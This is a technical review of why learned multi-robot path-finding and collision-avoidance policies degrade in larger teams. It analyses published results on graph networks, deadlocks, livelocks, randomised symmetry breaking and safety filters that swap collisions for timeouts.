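A graph network usually combines information in several rounds. After one round, a robot's vector depends on its neighbours, and after two it also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A change in neighbour count therefore affects later rounds too.

In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) studied larger graphs with local structures that never occurred in the smaller training graphs. If the points in a graph are otherwise identical, a point's local structure after one round of message passing is its neighbour count. After two rounds, it also includes the neighbour counts of its neighbours. They prove that if every large graph contains a new local structure, some network with a few extra layers solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily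 large error on all the large ones.

For example, a network can count the lines in a graph by adding up every point's neighbour count and dividing by two, which works at any size. Another network could do the same but produce a meaningless neighbour count for any point with more than ten neighbours. If the training graphs contain no such points, both networks have zero training error, and testing on more small graphs can't distinguish them.

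The theorem proves only that a bad solution exists, and training might still find the good one. To test this, Yehudai and colleagues used a network with random weights to label random graphs and trained another network to reproduce the labels, so a perfect solution existed for every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 points, and each pair was linked with probability 0.3, which gives 12 to 15 neighbours per point on average. The trained network had almost no error on new graphs of this size, but its error grew as the graphs approached 150 points and about 45 neighbours per point.

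Lowering the link probability to keep the neighbour count the same made the network do much better on large graphs. In another test with 100 points, the error was lowest at a link probability of 0.15, which again gives about 15 neighbours. The change in local structure therefore caused most of the failure, more than the larger number of points did. Networks with more rounds did worse, as the theory predicts.

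The same problem appeared in seven datasets of real molecules and social networks, where average accuracy fell from 70.0 percent on small graphs to 63.5 percent on the largest. Extra training on the local structures of unlabelled large graphs raised accuracy on the largest graphs to 67.5 percent. None of these tasks involves moving robots, and a robot's neighbours are not linked at random, so these results don't predict how often a fleet will fail.

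### Several conflicts at once

A network trained mostly on encounters between two robots can choose badly when it meets several robots at once, even if it has perfect information about every neighbour. Each encounter may be easy to solve on its own, but the solutions may conflict with each other.

If a robot and its stationary neighbour are each 1 metre wide and their centres are 2 metres apart, the robot will hit the neighbour if it drives straight at any heading within 30 degrees of it. The neighbour therefore blocks 60 of the 360 degrees. Three such neighbours spread around the robot block half of its headings, and six evenly spaced ones block all of them. A robot that swerves around one neighbour in such a crowd is likely to head towards another. If it stops instead, it avoids driving into the others but may stay stuck.

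*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes this problem in encounters between three aircraft. The researchers searched a simulator for likely near-collisions involving an aircraft collision avoidance system. In one encounter, an aircraft tried to avoid a second one while manoeuvring away from a third. In others, the messages that tell each pair which aircraft should climb and which should descend contradicted each other. An aircraft with contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it, but in these encounters all three had contradictory messages, so none manoeuvred. The paper calls the encounters extremely challenging and leaves open whether any satisfactory solution existed, so these failures may not all be mistakes by the system.

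Combining solutions for pairs can also overestimate the value of a turn. The method of Li and colleagues calculates a turn's value against each intruder by assuming that the aircraft will then make the best possible moves against that intruder. With two intruders, the best next moves may be opposite turns, and the aircraft can't make both. Each value is then too high, even if the system uses the minimum. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network in simulated encounters with several intruders and used its output to correct the combined values. They report that the corrected system was more efficient in dense airspace and kept a high level of safety.

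Other agents also become harder to predict as their number grows. Everett and colleagues explain that older versions of their method assumed every neighbour would keep its current velocity for the next second. This assumption becomes less accurate with more agents, because a neighbour is more likely to turn to avoid somebody else. A policy that has learned to expect cooperation has a similar problem. In training with two robots, each might learn to swerve half the necessary distance and rely on the other for the rest. If the other robot has to swerve the opposite way to avoid a third, half the distance isn't enough.

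Three-way conflicts increase faster than two-robot encounters as robots are added. Going from four robots to eight raises the number of possible pairs from 6 to 28, but the number of possible groups of three rises from 4 to 56. If each group of three were as likely to converge on one spot as before, three-way conflicts would become 14 times as common. Koirala and Campbell's test with four to eight agents recorded too few collisions to reveal such an effect.

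### Three nearest neighbours against all of them

In 2018, Everett and colleagues published an early comparison of how such policies fail. The older policy, SA-CADRL, used the three nearest neighbours and had trained with up to four agents. The newer policy, GA3C-CADRL, used every neighbour, feeding them one at a time, from farthest to nearest, into a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-length memory after each input. They tested one version of the newer policy after training with two to four agents and another after further training with up to ten.

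Each policy ran the same 500 random scenarios for each team size. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with a collision, then the percentage in which an agent got stuck short of its goal.

| Agents | Arena | Three nearest, trained with up to 4 | All neighbours, trained with up to 4 | All neighbours, trained with up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 4 m | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
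| 6 | 4 × 4 m | 1.6 / 7.8 | 2.8 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 × 4 m | 1.6 / 13.6 | 5.8 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 1.0 |
| 10 | 6 × 6 m | 6.6 / 14.2 | 8.6 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 1.6 |

The policy with three neighbours got stuck much more often than it crashed. In larger teams, the newer policy mostly collided. With eight agents, the older policy had the fewest collisions of the three policies but by far the most failures.

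The older policy also used a different learning method, explicitly predicted its neighbours' movements, and trained with noise in the positions, so this difference can't be attributed to the number of neighbours alone.

The two versions of the newer policy allow a better comparison because they have the same network and faced the same scenarios. With ten agents, the version trained with up to four collided in 43 of 500 scenarios (8.6 percent), while the other collided in 12 (2.4 percent). Ten agents could therefore cross the arena with far fewer collisions than the first version had. Its small training teams probably explain most of the gap, although the second version also trained for about a quarter more episodes, which may have helped.

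The arena for ten agents was larger, so the density was similar to that with four (0.28 agents per square metre instead of 0.25). The version trained with up to four agents failed in 11.0 percent of scenarios with ten, compared with 1.8 percent with four. If each agent had stayed as reliable as in the team of four and failed independently, the failure rate would have been about 4.4 percent. The policy's input changed even though the density barely did, because the policy took in every agent in the arena and the number of neighbours rose from three to nine. Trips were also longer, which gave the agents more time to fail.

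### From three learning vehicles to five

In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (July 2026), Lifshits, Bilik and Katz found a smaller increase in collisions at road intersections without traffic lights. They trained a system with three learning vehicles and tested it with five, without further training. The system had no collisions in 100 episodes with three learning vehicles, but six of 100 episodes with five ended in collisions. Every vehicle crossed safely in the other 94.

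A central network reads the positions and velocities of the vehicles and broadcasts a plan of four numbers. Once per second, each vehicle combines the plan with its own position and velocity and either speeds up or slows down. The plan is its only information about the rest of the traffic. When Lifshits and colleagues replaced the plan with zeros, the average reward fell from 56.6 to −304.7, so the vehicles depend heavily on it. Each vehicle's input has the same length for any fleet size, but the central network still has to plan for the extra vehicles. If the plan is poor, every vehicle receives it at the same moment.

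The step from three to five may be smaller than it sounds. According to the description of the experiments, the training scenes already held five vehicles, three of them learning and two driving at a constant speed. If so, the test kept the same number of vehicles at the intersection but replaced two predictable ones with two that respond to the plan. The central network has slots for five vehicles and fills unused ones with zeros. Lifshits and colleagues don't make clear whether the two constant-speed vehicles occupied slots during training. If they did, the network had already been trained on full inputs. Otherwise, some of its weights had never been trained, and a 94 percent success rate would be surprisingly good.

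The sample is also small. Six failures in 100 independent episodes are compatible with a true failure rate of between about 2 and 13 percent. But the episodes may not have been independent, because the study has only 72 starting configurations and removed all randomness from the policy during evaluation. If the test with five learning vehicles drew at random from the same set, its 100 episodes would have covered only about 54 configurations, and some of the six collisions could be repeats. All the results come from a single random seed, so another training run might do better or worse. This network can't be tested with six vehicles because its input has no slot for a sixth.

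## Deadlock and livelock in larger teams

A team can avoid every collision and still never finish its task. For example, when Everett and colleagues tested a three-neighbour policy with eight agents, the agents rarely collided but often got stuck. Agents running the same policy are prone to this because they often have to take different actions to get past each other, and copies of one policy tend to take the same action.

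### Two robots in one aisle

Suppose two of the warehouse robots meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide. Each has a wall on either side, another robot 1 metre ahead, and its goal straight ahead beyond that robot. The policy receives positions relative to the robot it runs on, so both copies receive the same numbers. If the policy is deterministic, the same input always produces the same action, and both robots do the same thing. Every option fails:

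- If both drive forward, they collide, or the simulator turns their moves into waits.
- If both wait, nothing changes. The next input is the same, so they wait again, and the result is a deadlock.
- If both reverse, they leave the aisle at the same time and later drive back in at the same time, which is a livelock.

When two robots meet in an aisle wide enough for only one, one has to drive on while the other backs out. If both use the same deterministic policy and receive the same input, they will take the same action, however long the policy was trained. This is a problem only when the task requires different actions. In an aisle two robots wide, both could keep right and pass.

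Memory and radio alone don't solve the problem. If both robots start with the same memory and receive the same input, they send the same message, receive the same message and store the same memory, so they are still identical at the next step. Dana Angluin proved a general version of this in 1980, showing that identical processors without names in a symmetric network can't take on different roles by any deterministic procedure. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) applies this result to learned policies. It also cites a 2005 proof by Case and colleagues that agents without unique identifiers need random bits to coordinate in games of this kind.

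Their simplest test is a game in which two players each choose one of two actions and score only if they choose differently. Players trained with any of six existing learning methods never scored when both took the action that the policy rated highest. When they sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities, they scored half the time, no better than chance. Language-model agents have the same problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model divide up targets without communicating, and found that they never completed an episode when their outputs contained no randomness.

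Real robots rarely receive identical inputs, since their sensors are noisy and one robot usually arrives a little earlier. This difference can break the deadlock only if it changes one robot's action, and a slight difference may not. Suppose each robot takes its highest-scoring action, and the policy gives waiting a score of 0.70 for one robot and 0.69 for the other. If every other action scores lower, both robots still wait.

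Unique ID numbers would also break the symmetry. In one of Müller's simulations, each vehicle's input includes its own ID, so a policy could learn that vehicle 1 goes before vehicle 2. However, a policy trained with vehicles 1 to 4 has never received the number 7, which makes the ID another unfamiliar input in a larger team.

### Rings and oscillation

Müller identifies two basic sources of deadlock on a grid. Robots can meet head-on in a single-lane passage, or they can compete for space at an intersection, where they can end up waiting for each other in a circle.

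The smallest ring on a square grid has four robots in a 2 × 2 block of cells, each needing the cell that the next one occupies. If every robot waits for its cell to become free, none moves. Each robot's immediate situation looks like an ordinary queue, with a stationary robot in front. Waiting is the right action in a queue, so a policy that learned to queue well will keep the four robots deadlocked.

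All four robots could escape by moving at the same time. The usual rules of multi-agent pathfinding allow this, because no two robots would share a cell or swap places. But each robot would have to drive towards an occupied cell and rely on the robot there to leave in time, and a safety filter might block that move.

Robots trained in small teams get little practice with rings, which are closed circles of neighbouring cells where each robot blocks another. Apart from two robots facing each other, a ring on a square grid has at least four cells, so a team of three can't form one. A team of four can form one only if all four robots meet at the same spot, while a team of eight contains 70 different groups of four that could form one.

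Larger rings take more robots to jam, so a jam can start abruptly as robots are added. Suppose robots are circling a storage block on a loop of 12 cells. With 11 robots, one cell is free. The robot behind it moves up, which frees a cell for the next robot, and traffic keeps flowing slowly. With 12 robots, no cell is free, and if every robot waits for one, they all stop.

Whether a robot in a ring can move depends on the whole group, so a network that compares robots two at a time may miss the deadlock. In *Pairwise Is Not Enough*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) compared a path-finding network that weighed each neighbour separately with an otherwise identical one that combined nearby agents into groups and weighed the groups. On crowded warehouse maps, the team success rate was 2.3 percent for the first network and 39.8 percent for the second. Grouping also reduces the dilution of attention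 in a crowd, so better handling of rings may explain only part of the gain.

A team can also get stuck in a loop while its robots keep moving. If the policy is deterministic and has no memory, and the simulator adds no randomness, a team that returns to an earlier arrangement will keep repeating what it did after that arrangement. Two robots that both step aside and then both step back complete such a loop in two steps. Raising the time limit from 500 to 5,000 steps would only add more repetitions.

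### Randomness suited to a smaller team

Random choices can break these loops, but the right amount of randomness depends on how many robots are involved. Suppose several robots are waiting at the entrance to a single-lane aisle, and exactly one must go. In each round, every robot goes with probability q. If nobody goes, or if two or more go and have to back out, they all try again. With N robots, the chance that exactly one goes is

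N × q × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹

Here q is the chance that a particular robot goes, and (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others stay. We multiply by N because any robot could be the one that goes.

With two robots that each go with probability q = 1/2, a round succeeds, meaning exactly one robot goes, half the time. With eight robots and the same q, only 3 percent of rounds succeed, because several robots nearly always go at once. The average wait for a success rises from 2 rounds to 32. If each of the eight robots instead goes with probability 1/8, 39 percent of rounds succeed. The table shows the average number of rounds until one robot gets through.

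| Robots waiting | q = 1/2 | q = 1/4 | q = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 19 | 3.7 |

A time limit turns these waits into failures. If an episode allows 32 rounds, two robots at q = 1/2 will almost certainly succeed, but eight robots with the same q will fail 36 percent of the time.

The best value of q is 1/N, which keeps the chance of success per round above 36 percent for any number of robots, so random choices can work in a large team. But q has to fall as more robots compete. Training with two robots doesn't reward a policy for learning this, and in operation the policy can adjust q only if its input reflects how many others are waiting. A policy that learned q = 1/4 with four robots would still work with eight but would be slow with sixteen.

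Conditions in most warehouses are less harsh than in the example, because N is the number of robots competing for one aisle, which is normally smaller than the whole team, and those robots rarely arrive at the same moment.

A large team can have several lock-ups at once, and it finishes only when all of them have cleared. If a stuck pair of agents has a 10 percent chance of getting free at each step, it takes 10 steps on average. With eight such pairs in different parts of a building, the last one takes about 26 steps on average.

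### Drawing a random order

Robots can also use randomness to agree on who goes first. In the method of Patil and colleagues, every agent draws a random number at each time step and broadcasts it. All the agents run the same network, but they receive different information because the network leaves out agents with lower numbers when it computes an agent's action. The agent with the highest number therefore acts without regard to the others, and every other agent takes account only of those ranked above it.

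This works only if no two agents draw the same number. If each draws one of 16 values, two agents get different numbers 94 percent of the time, but eight agents all do so only 12 percent of the time. Longer numbers make ties rare. With 65,536 possible values, the chance of any tie among eight agents is less than 1 in 2,000.

The order alone isn't enough, because the policy also has to learn what to do at each rank. When two or three players of the game all had to choose different actions, the method always succeeded if it had trained with the same number of players. Patil and colleagues then trained it with two players and three possible actions and tested it with three players. It never succeeded, even when the players drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. Choosing uniformly at random would have succeeded 22 percent of the time. The method probably failed because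 two players need only two of the three actions, so the policy never learned to use the third.

Training directly with more players is also difficult because random play rarely earns a reward, so the learning algorithm has very few successes to learn from. Random play succeeds 3.8 percent of the time with five players and five actions, and only 0.24 percent with eight players and eight actions. With five players, training failed even after the researchers added intermediate rewards.

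In another task, simulated agents gathered food that reappeared at random places. The random order made little difference there because the agents' surroundings already gave them different inputs.

The random order mattered much more in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft. After training with five units a side, the method won 49.7 percent of battles with eight a side. Without the random order, the same network won none. It also won none when the researchers replaced the order with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. This is good evidence that noise is no substitute for an agreed order, though it comes from a combat game in which the number of opponents also changed. In the five-unit battles used for training, however, the win rate was 83 percent with the order and 100 percent without it.

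For a warehouse fleet, the method would also need a radio link that delivers every robot's number to the others within one time step.

### 128 agents in crowded rooms

Jain and colleagues examined what individual agents were doing when their full system failed, not just how often it timed out. They trained the system to imitate paths from the LaCAM planner, using 16 to 32 agents on grids of up to 21 × 21 cells. They tested it with 128 agents on 23 × 23 maps of small, connected rooms. Obstacles filled 34 to 42 percent of each map, so the agents occupied about 40 percent of the free cells. A conventional rule resolved conflicting moves to prevent collisions, and each episode lasted up to 512 steps.

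The whole team succeeded in 61 percent of 128 episodes. In the failed episodes, an average of 97.3 percent of the 128 agents were at their goals when time ran out, leaving three or four elsewhere. Jain and colleagues sorted these agents by how they had moved before the end.

| Label | Rule | Share of agents not at their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The agent stayed in the same cell for its last five actions | 3.4% |
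| Livelock | The agent only moved back and forth between cells, at least three times, before the time limit | 46.4% |
| Time limit | Neither of the above | 50.2% |

The 61 percent success rate implies about 50 failed episodes and roughly 170 agents that weren't at their goals. About six of those agents were in deadlock and 80 in livelock.

About 90 percent of these agents had reached their goals earlier and then moved away. In a crowded room, an agent that stays on its goal can block a doorway, so it has to step aside for others and then find a way back. Every livelocked agent was moving between just two cells. It may often have been returning to its goal and then having to leave again, but the paper doesn't say which cells they were.

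The deadlock figure depends heavily on the rule for counting deadlocked agents. The rule would exclude an agent that had been blocked for 400 steps if it had moved once in its last five actions, but include one that had joined a moving queue five steps before the end. The livelock rule can also miss agents that circle through many cells.

The remaining 50.2 percent is therefore a mixture. Some of these agents may have left their goals shortly before the end, and others may have been in loops that the rule doesn't recognise. Distance alone is unlikely to explain the whole group, because crossing an empty map of this size from corner to corner takes only 44 steps.

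The failures were also concentrated in a minority of episodes. Across all 128 episodes, about 99 percent of agents finished at their goals. If agents had failed independently, the whole team would have finished at its goals in only about 26 percent of episodes. The actual rate was 61 percent, which makes sense if agents usually get stuck in groups.

These lock-ups happened even though the agents drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. The full system also includes a small network that can make those choices less random. With this network, paths were shorter but the team success rate was lower. This fits the idea that randomness helps agents escape lock-ups, although Jain and colleagues didn't check whether livelocks became more common.

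A simpler version without this network and several other additions succeeded more often in the same rooms, completing 75 percent of episodes. Its agents' total time was 2.35 times that of LaCAM's agents, compared with 1.63 times for the full system. The full system is more efficient on average but leaves a few agents stuck more often. An operator who needs every robot to finish might prefer the simpler version.

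### Four robots in training, eighteen in the test

Müller trained policies with four robots, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and then ran them with more and more robots on two maps. One map was a warehouse with single-lane aisles, and the other was a production hall with one-lane and two-lane roads and some dead ends. He also tested two conventional planners, a multi-agent version of A* search and conflict-based search (CBS).

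| Method | Warehouse | Production hall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High success up to 8 robots, then a gradual decline, none beyond 17 | High success up to 8, steep decline beyond 10, none at 18 |
| IMPALA | Slightly lower than PPO, none at 16 | Similar to PPO, none at 17 |
| CBS | Moderate success up to 9, none beyond 13 | Lower from the start, none at 13 |
| Multi-agent A* | Below half at 6, none beyond 8 | Very unreliable at 5, none at 8 |

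PPO's decline in the production hall is far too large to come only from having more robots that could fail. With four robots, 97 percent of runs succeeded. If each robot had stayed as reliable and failed independently, 87 percent of runs with 18 robots would have succeeded. According to Müller, the simulation excludes collisions, so a failed run means at least one robot didn't arrive. He doesn't report how many failed runs ended in deadlock or livelock.

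The planners failed for a different reason, most likely because they ran out of time. They had one minute to find a complete set of paths. In a version of the warehouse with dead ends, PPO brought all four robots to their goals in all 100 test cases, so every case had a solution. On the same starts and goals, multi-agent A* succeeded in 23 cases and CBS in 33. Computing time probably also explains why the planners did worse with more robots.

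The way these planners search makes this plausible. The pseudocode for Müller's version of A* searches combinations of all the robots' moves, although he describes theَmethod as decentralised, with robots adjusting their paths as they go. Eight robots have 390,625 combinations at every step. CBS first plans a separate path for each robot. Whenever two paths conflict, it branches into alternatives that each make one of the robots avoid the conflict, so a crowded single-lane aisle can create a very large number of branches.

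Other planners avoid much of this work. LaCAM, which doesn't require the best possible paths, solved every warehouse episode with 192 robots in tests by Tang and colleagues. The thesis therefore shows that a learned policy can still work where two slow planners fail, but not that conventional planning fails with 18 robots.

Two further tests would make PPO's failure easier to interpret. No method solved any case with 18 robots in the production hall, so some of those cases may have been impossible or may have needed more time than the episode allowed. Running LaCAM on them would settle this. The thesis also has no policy trained with eight or sixteen robots. Training one would show how much of the decline comes from the small training team and how much from the crowded map.

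Training on small deadlocks didn't help much either. Müller built miniature maps that force a conflict within a few steps, such as a corridor with no room to pass and a four-way intersection. PPO usually learned to solve these maps when trained on them. He then trained policies on different combinations of maps, using a similar number of training steps for each, and tested them on four larger layouts. PPO trained only on the production hall succeeded in 34.3 percent of test episodes. Adding the miniature conflicts to its training lowered this to 9.7 percent, while adding a second full-size warehouse raised it to 57.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a policy's ability to resolve a two-robot standoff on a tiny map may not carry over to a real floor.

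### Narrow corridors

The shape of the map can matter as much as the number of agents. In *MAPF-World*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the failures of a path-finding policy that predicts what will happen nearby, including its neighbours' next moves, before selecting an action. In open maps, 92 percent of individual agents reached their goals, compared with only 45 percent in maps with narrow corridors. Failed episodes typically timed out after agents had stopped, moved back and forth, or made very slow progress.

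Predicting neighbours' moves should help robots yield, but the policy looks only two steps ahead. A robot halfway along a 20-cell aisle may have to back up ten cells before another can pass, and for most of that time the prediction ends before the aisle clears. When Yang and colleagues extended the prediction to three steps, the team success rate fell, probably because prediction errors accumulated.

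The policy also predicted intended moves less accurately for agents that didn't reach their goals (66 percent correct) than for those that did (75 percent). Poor predictions may cause jams, but moves may also be harder to predict in a jam than in free-flowing traffic, so this comparison doesn't show which comes first.

Agents with many neighbours succeeded less often than those with few, but success didn't fall steadily as crowding increased. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures come from a combination of congestion, map layout, short-term predictions and each agent's limited view.

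Some of the drop from 92 to 45 percent may come from the time limit. The test maps with the narrowest corridors are mostly city maps of 256 × 256 cells, where agents have 128 steps to arrive, the same as on random maps and mazes of at most 21 × 21 cells. If trips on the city maps are longer, some agents may have run out of time without getting stuck.

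## Timeouts when a safety filter prevents collisions

A safety filter sits between a policy and a robot's motors. It replaces any action that it predicts would lead to a collision and passes on the rest unchanged. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of one widely studied approach, describes safety as the requirement that bad things don't happen and liveness as the requirement that good things eventually happen. A filter normally enforces only safety. If the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, the filter keeps replacing them, and the episode may end at the time limit.

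### Checking a move against 36 laser readings

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, built a filter that uses a robot's own laser scanner. In simulation, the scanner covers the 180 degrees in front of the robot with 36 beams, about 5 degrees apart. Each beam measures the distance to the first thing it hits. Whenever the policy proposes a forward speed and a turning rate, the filter goes through four steps:

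1. It predicts the robot's position a short time later. At a constant speed and turning rate, the robot follows a circular arc or, if it barely turns, a straight line.
2. It places a disc with a fixed safety radius around the predicted position.
3. It compares the disc with the reading of every beam in that direction. The action passes if the disc lies within the scanner's range and nearer than anything the beams hit.
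4. If the action fails, the filter tries others, at the proposed speed or 80 percent of it, with turning rates that point the robot towards clear beams. It picks the passing action closest to the proposed one.

The third step amounts to computing

h = the smaller of (scanner range − d) and (shortest relevant reading − d)

where d is the distance from the robot to the far edge of the disc. The action passes if h is zero or more.

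Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, the filter looks one second ahead, and the safety radius is 0.3 metres. The far edge of the disc is then 0.8 metres away. If a parked robot stands 0.7 metres ahead, h is −0.1 and the action fails. At 80 percent of the speed, the far edge is 0.7 metres away, so the slower action passes. If the parked robot is 0.6 metres ahead, the slower action fails too, and the robot has to turn.

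The readings show where other robots are now, so the check treats moving robots as stationary. The alternatives don't include stopping, and Xiao and colleagues don't say what happens if none of them passes. If the policy keeps proposing full speed towards a blocked goal, this filter will mostly steer the robot somewhere else.

### Five to eight robots

Xiao and colleagues ran 100 trials with each team size from five to eight robots. The table gives the team success rate, and its last two columns add a calculation that assumes robots fail independently.

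| Robots | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Success if each robot stayed as reliable as with five | Implied success per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| 7 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 83.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 81.5% | 95.3% |

No trial ended in a collision, although 100 trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 3 percent. Every failure was a timeout, and timeouts rose from 12 to 32 percent.

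Xiao and colleagues attribute the timeouts to congestion near the goals. Robots that arrive first stop there and take up the limited space. The safety filter prevents later robots from forcing their way in, so they wander or wait outside until time runs out.

If robots failed independently and each were as reliable in a team of eight as in a team of five, success would still have fallen to 81.5 percent. On that assumption, about a third of the 20-point fall comes from having more robots that can fail, and the rest comes from robots doing worse in the larger team. The split is rough, because one badly parked robot can block several others, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how many robots were short of their goals at each timeout.

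The drop from 88 to 84 percent could easily be chance. With 100 trials per row, a gap at least that large would appear nearly half the time even if the true rates were equal, whereas one as large as the drop from 88 to 68 percent would appear less than 1 time in 1,000. The evidence that individual robots did worse is weaker, because the 13.5 points left after the arithmetic are only about twice their standard error.

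It's also unclear whether this is a failure to generalize from a smaller team, because Xiao and colleagues don't give the training team size or say whether they retrained the policy for each row. They don't give the arena size or time limit either, so the eight robots may have been short of space, time or both. Their real-world test used four robots, fewer than any row in the table.

### Robots parked near the goals

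A parked robot blocks more space than it occupies, because the filter keeps a margin around it. If robots are 0.2 metres wide and the safety radius is 0.3 metres, the centre of a moving robot must stay at least 0.4 metres from the centre of a parked one. The moving robot can then pass between two parked robots only if their centres are at least 0.8 metres apart, although it would physically fit at 0.4 metres. The last robot in a team of eight may have to get past seven parked robots, compared with four in a team of five.

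The learned policy may also help keep late robots out. In training, a robot lost reward whenever its shortest laser reading fell below certain thresholds, so the policy probably learned to keep robots apart. The reward didn't penalise robots for blocking others. Xiao and colleagues also write that the sudden stops created situations that hadn't come up during exploration in training.

*PRIMAL* (2018), an early learned method for finding paths on grids, had the same problem. Its agents learned to hurry to their goals and never leave, even when moving aside would have ended the episode sooner and earned every agent more reward. *PRIMAL* added a penalty for staying on a goal while blocking another agent. An agent counted as blocking if removing it from the map shortened another agent's shortest path by more than ten steps.

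*Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) penalizes an agent 1 point per step for each agent it blocks, compared with 0.3 points for an ordinary step away from its goal. An agent that blocks three others therefore loses ten times as many points as one that steps aside. Such a penalty helps only if robots can still move after reaching their goals.

Repeating the trials with eight robots, but removing each one as soon as it arrives, could test Xiao and colleagues' explanation. If most of the timeouts disappear, parked robots caused them. If they remain, the robots are getting stuck on the way.

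### When the closest safe action is to stand still

Filters usually choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, and this rule can cause a deadlock even without parked robots. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved this for a filter that uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative in a safe region. For two robots, they used

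h = (distance between the robots)² − (safety distance)²

The filter allows only velocities at which h falls no faster than γh, where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The maximum speed at which the robots can approach each other therefore falls as the gap closes, and reaches zero at the safety distance.

Suppose two robots meet head-on, each with its goal straight ahead beyond the other. At the safety distance, the filter removes all forward motion. A sideways step would be safe, but it differs more from the proposed velocity than standing still does, so the filter never selects it. Both robots stop and stay stopped unless something disturbs them. Grover and colleagues proved that this happens even if one robot heads for its goal more aggressively than the other. A small push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. When three real robots deadlocked under this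 kind of filter, a person had to intervene.

They also showed that the number of arrangements in which robots can deadlock grows combinatorially with the size of the team. This count doesn't give the probability of a deadlock, because a team may rarely reach most of those arrangements. The proof doesn't cover the laser-based filter, which picks from a list of actions, but that filter is also designed to change the policy's action as little as possible.

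A filter can also include a condition for liveness. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a robot whose speed would lead to a deadlock changes its speed just enough to avoid the deadlock. The proof that such a change exists assumes that no two robots have the same velocity.

### Freezing agents or giving them priorities

On grids, researchers call a safety filter a collision shield. The version in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) replaces any move that would cause a collision with a wait, so two robots that try to swap places can deadlock.

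*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested one learned policy with both this freezing filter and a priority filter. In the priority filter, the agent with the highest priority reserves its preferred move. If another agent is in the way, that agent has to find a move next. If the blocking agent can't, the first agent tries its second choice, and so on down the policy's list of actions. An agent's priority drops to zero when it reaches its goal, so other agents can make it move out of their way.

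| Agents | Team success, freezing filter | Team success, priority filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% |

All the tests used a 32 × 32 map with obstacles in about a tenth of the cells, so 200 agents filled more than a fifth of the free space. Neither filter allows collisions, and both used the same network, so the difference in results comes from what each filter substitutes for an unsafe move. With 100 agents, the freezing filter made a policy that could nearly always finish fail more than half the time.

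These tests also support the idea that parked agents cause timeouts. Veerapaneni and colleagues watched the runs and found that agents resting on their goals contributed to most failures of the freezing filter with few agents, and of the priority filter with many. But moving parked agents doesn't completely solve the problem. In the crowded rooms that Jain and colleagues studied, most of the agents that weren't at their goals at the end had reached them earlier and then left.

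*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses the priority filter, as several recent studies did before it. A high success rate may then come more from the filter than from the learned policy. With 200 agents, the same priority rule succeeded 83 percent of the time without any learned policy, when it ranked moves by the exact remaining distance to the goal, compared with 59 percent when it used the network's preferences.

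A warehouse robot with only a laser scanner can't use this method on its own, because the robots have to agree on priorities and move aside for each other. The robots in the study by Xiao and colleagues exchange information within radio range, so they might be able to use a similar rule.

### Collisions traded for timeouts

A safety filter can prevent collisions without causing more timeouts. In the main comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the full system succeeded in 99 percent of trials with no collisions. Without the filter, it succeeded in 68 percent and collided in 31 percent. Timeouts made up about 1 percent of trials in both cases, so the filter replaced nearly all the collisions with successes. But Xiao and colleagues don't state the team size for this comparison, and they give no unfiltered results for five to eight robots, so we can't tell how many of the timeouts with eight robots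 would have been collisions without the filter.

The same comparison shows that a filter can hide a policy's weakness if only collisions are counted. Removing the attention mechanism from the policy lowered success to 82 percent, and simplifying the network that estimates rewards during training lowered it to 84 percent. With the filter on, none of the three systems had collisions, but the two weaker policies timed out more often.

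Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured this tradeoff more directly in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They used a filter during training but removed it before testing. Some policies learned from rewards, some by imitating the filter's corrections in near-collisions, and some from both. They trained every policy with three agents and four obstacles, but the test with 16 agents had two obstacles.

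| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Imitating the filter only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

With three agents, imitating the filter eliminated collisions but left nearly 7 percent of agents short of their goals. Under the filter itself, only 95 percent of agents reached their goals in these tight scenes, so the policies learned its tendency to wait. With 16 agents, adding rewards to imitation brought almost every agent to its goal but raised the share of episodes with collisions from 2 to 7 percent. An engineer can shift failures between timeouts and collisions by changing how much imitation and rewards each count in training.

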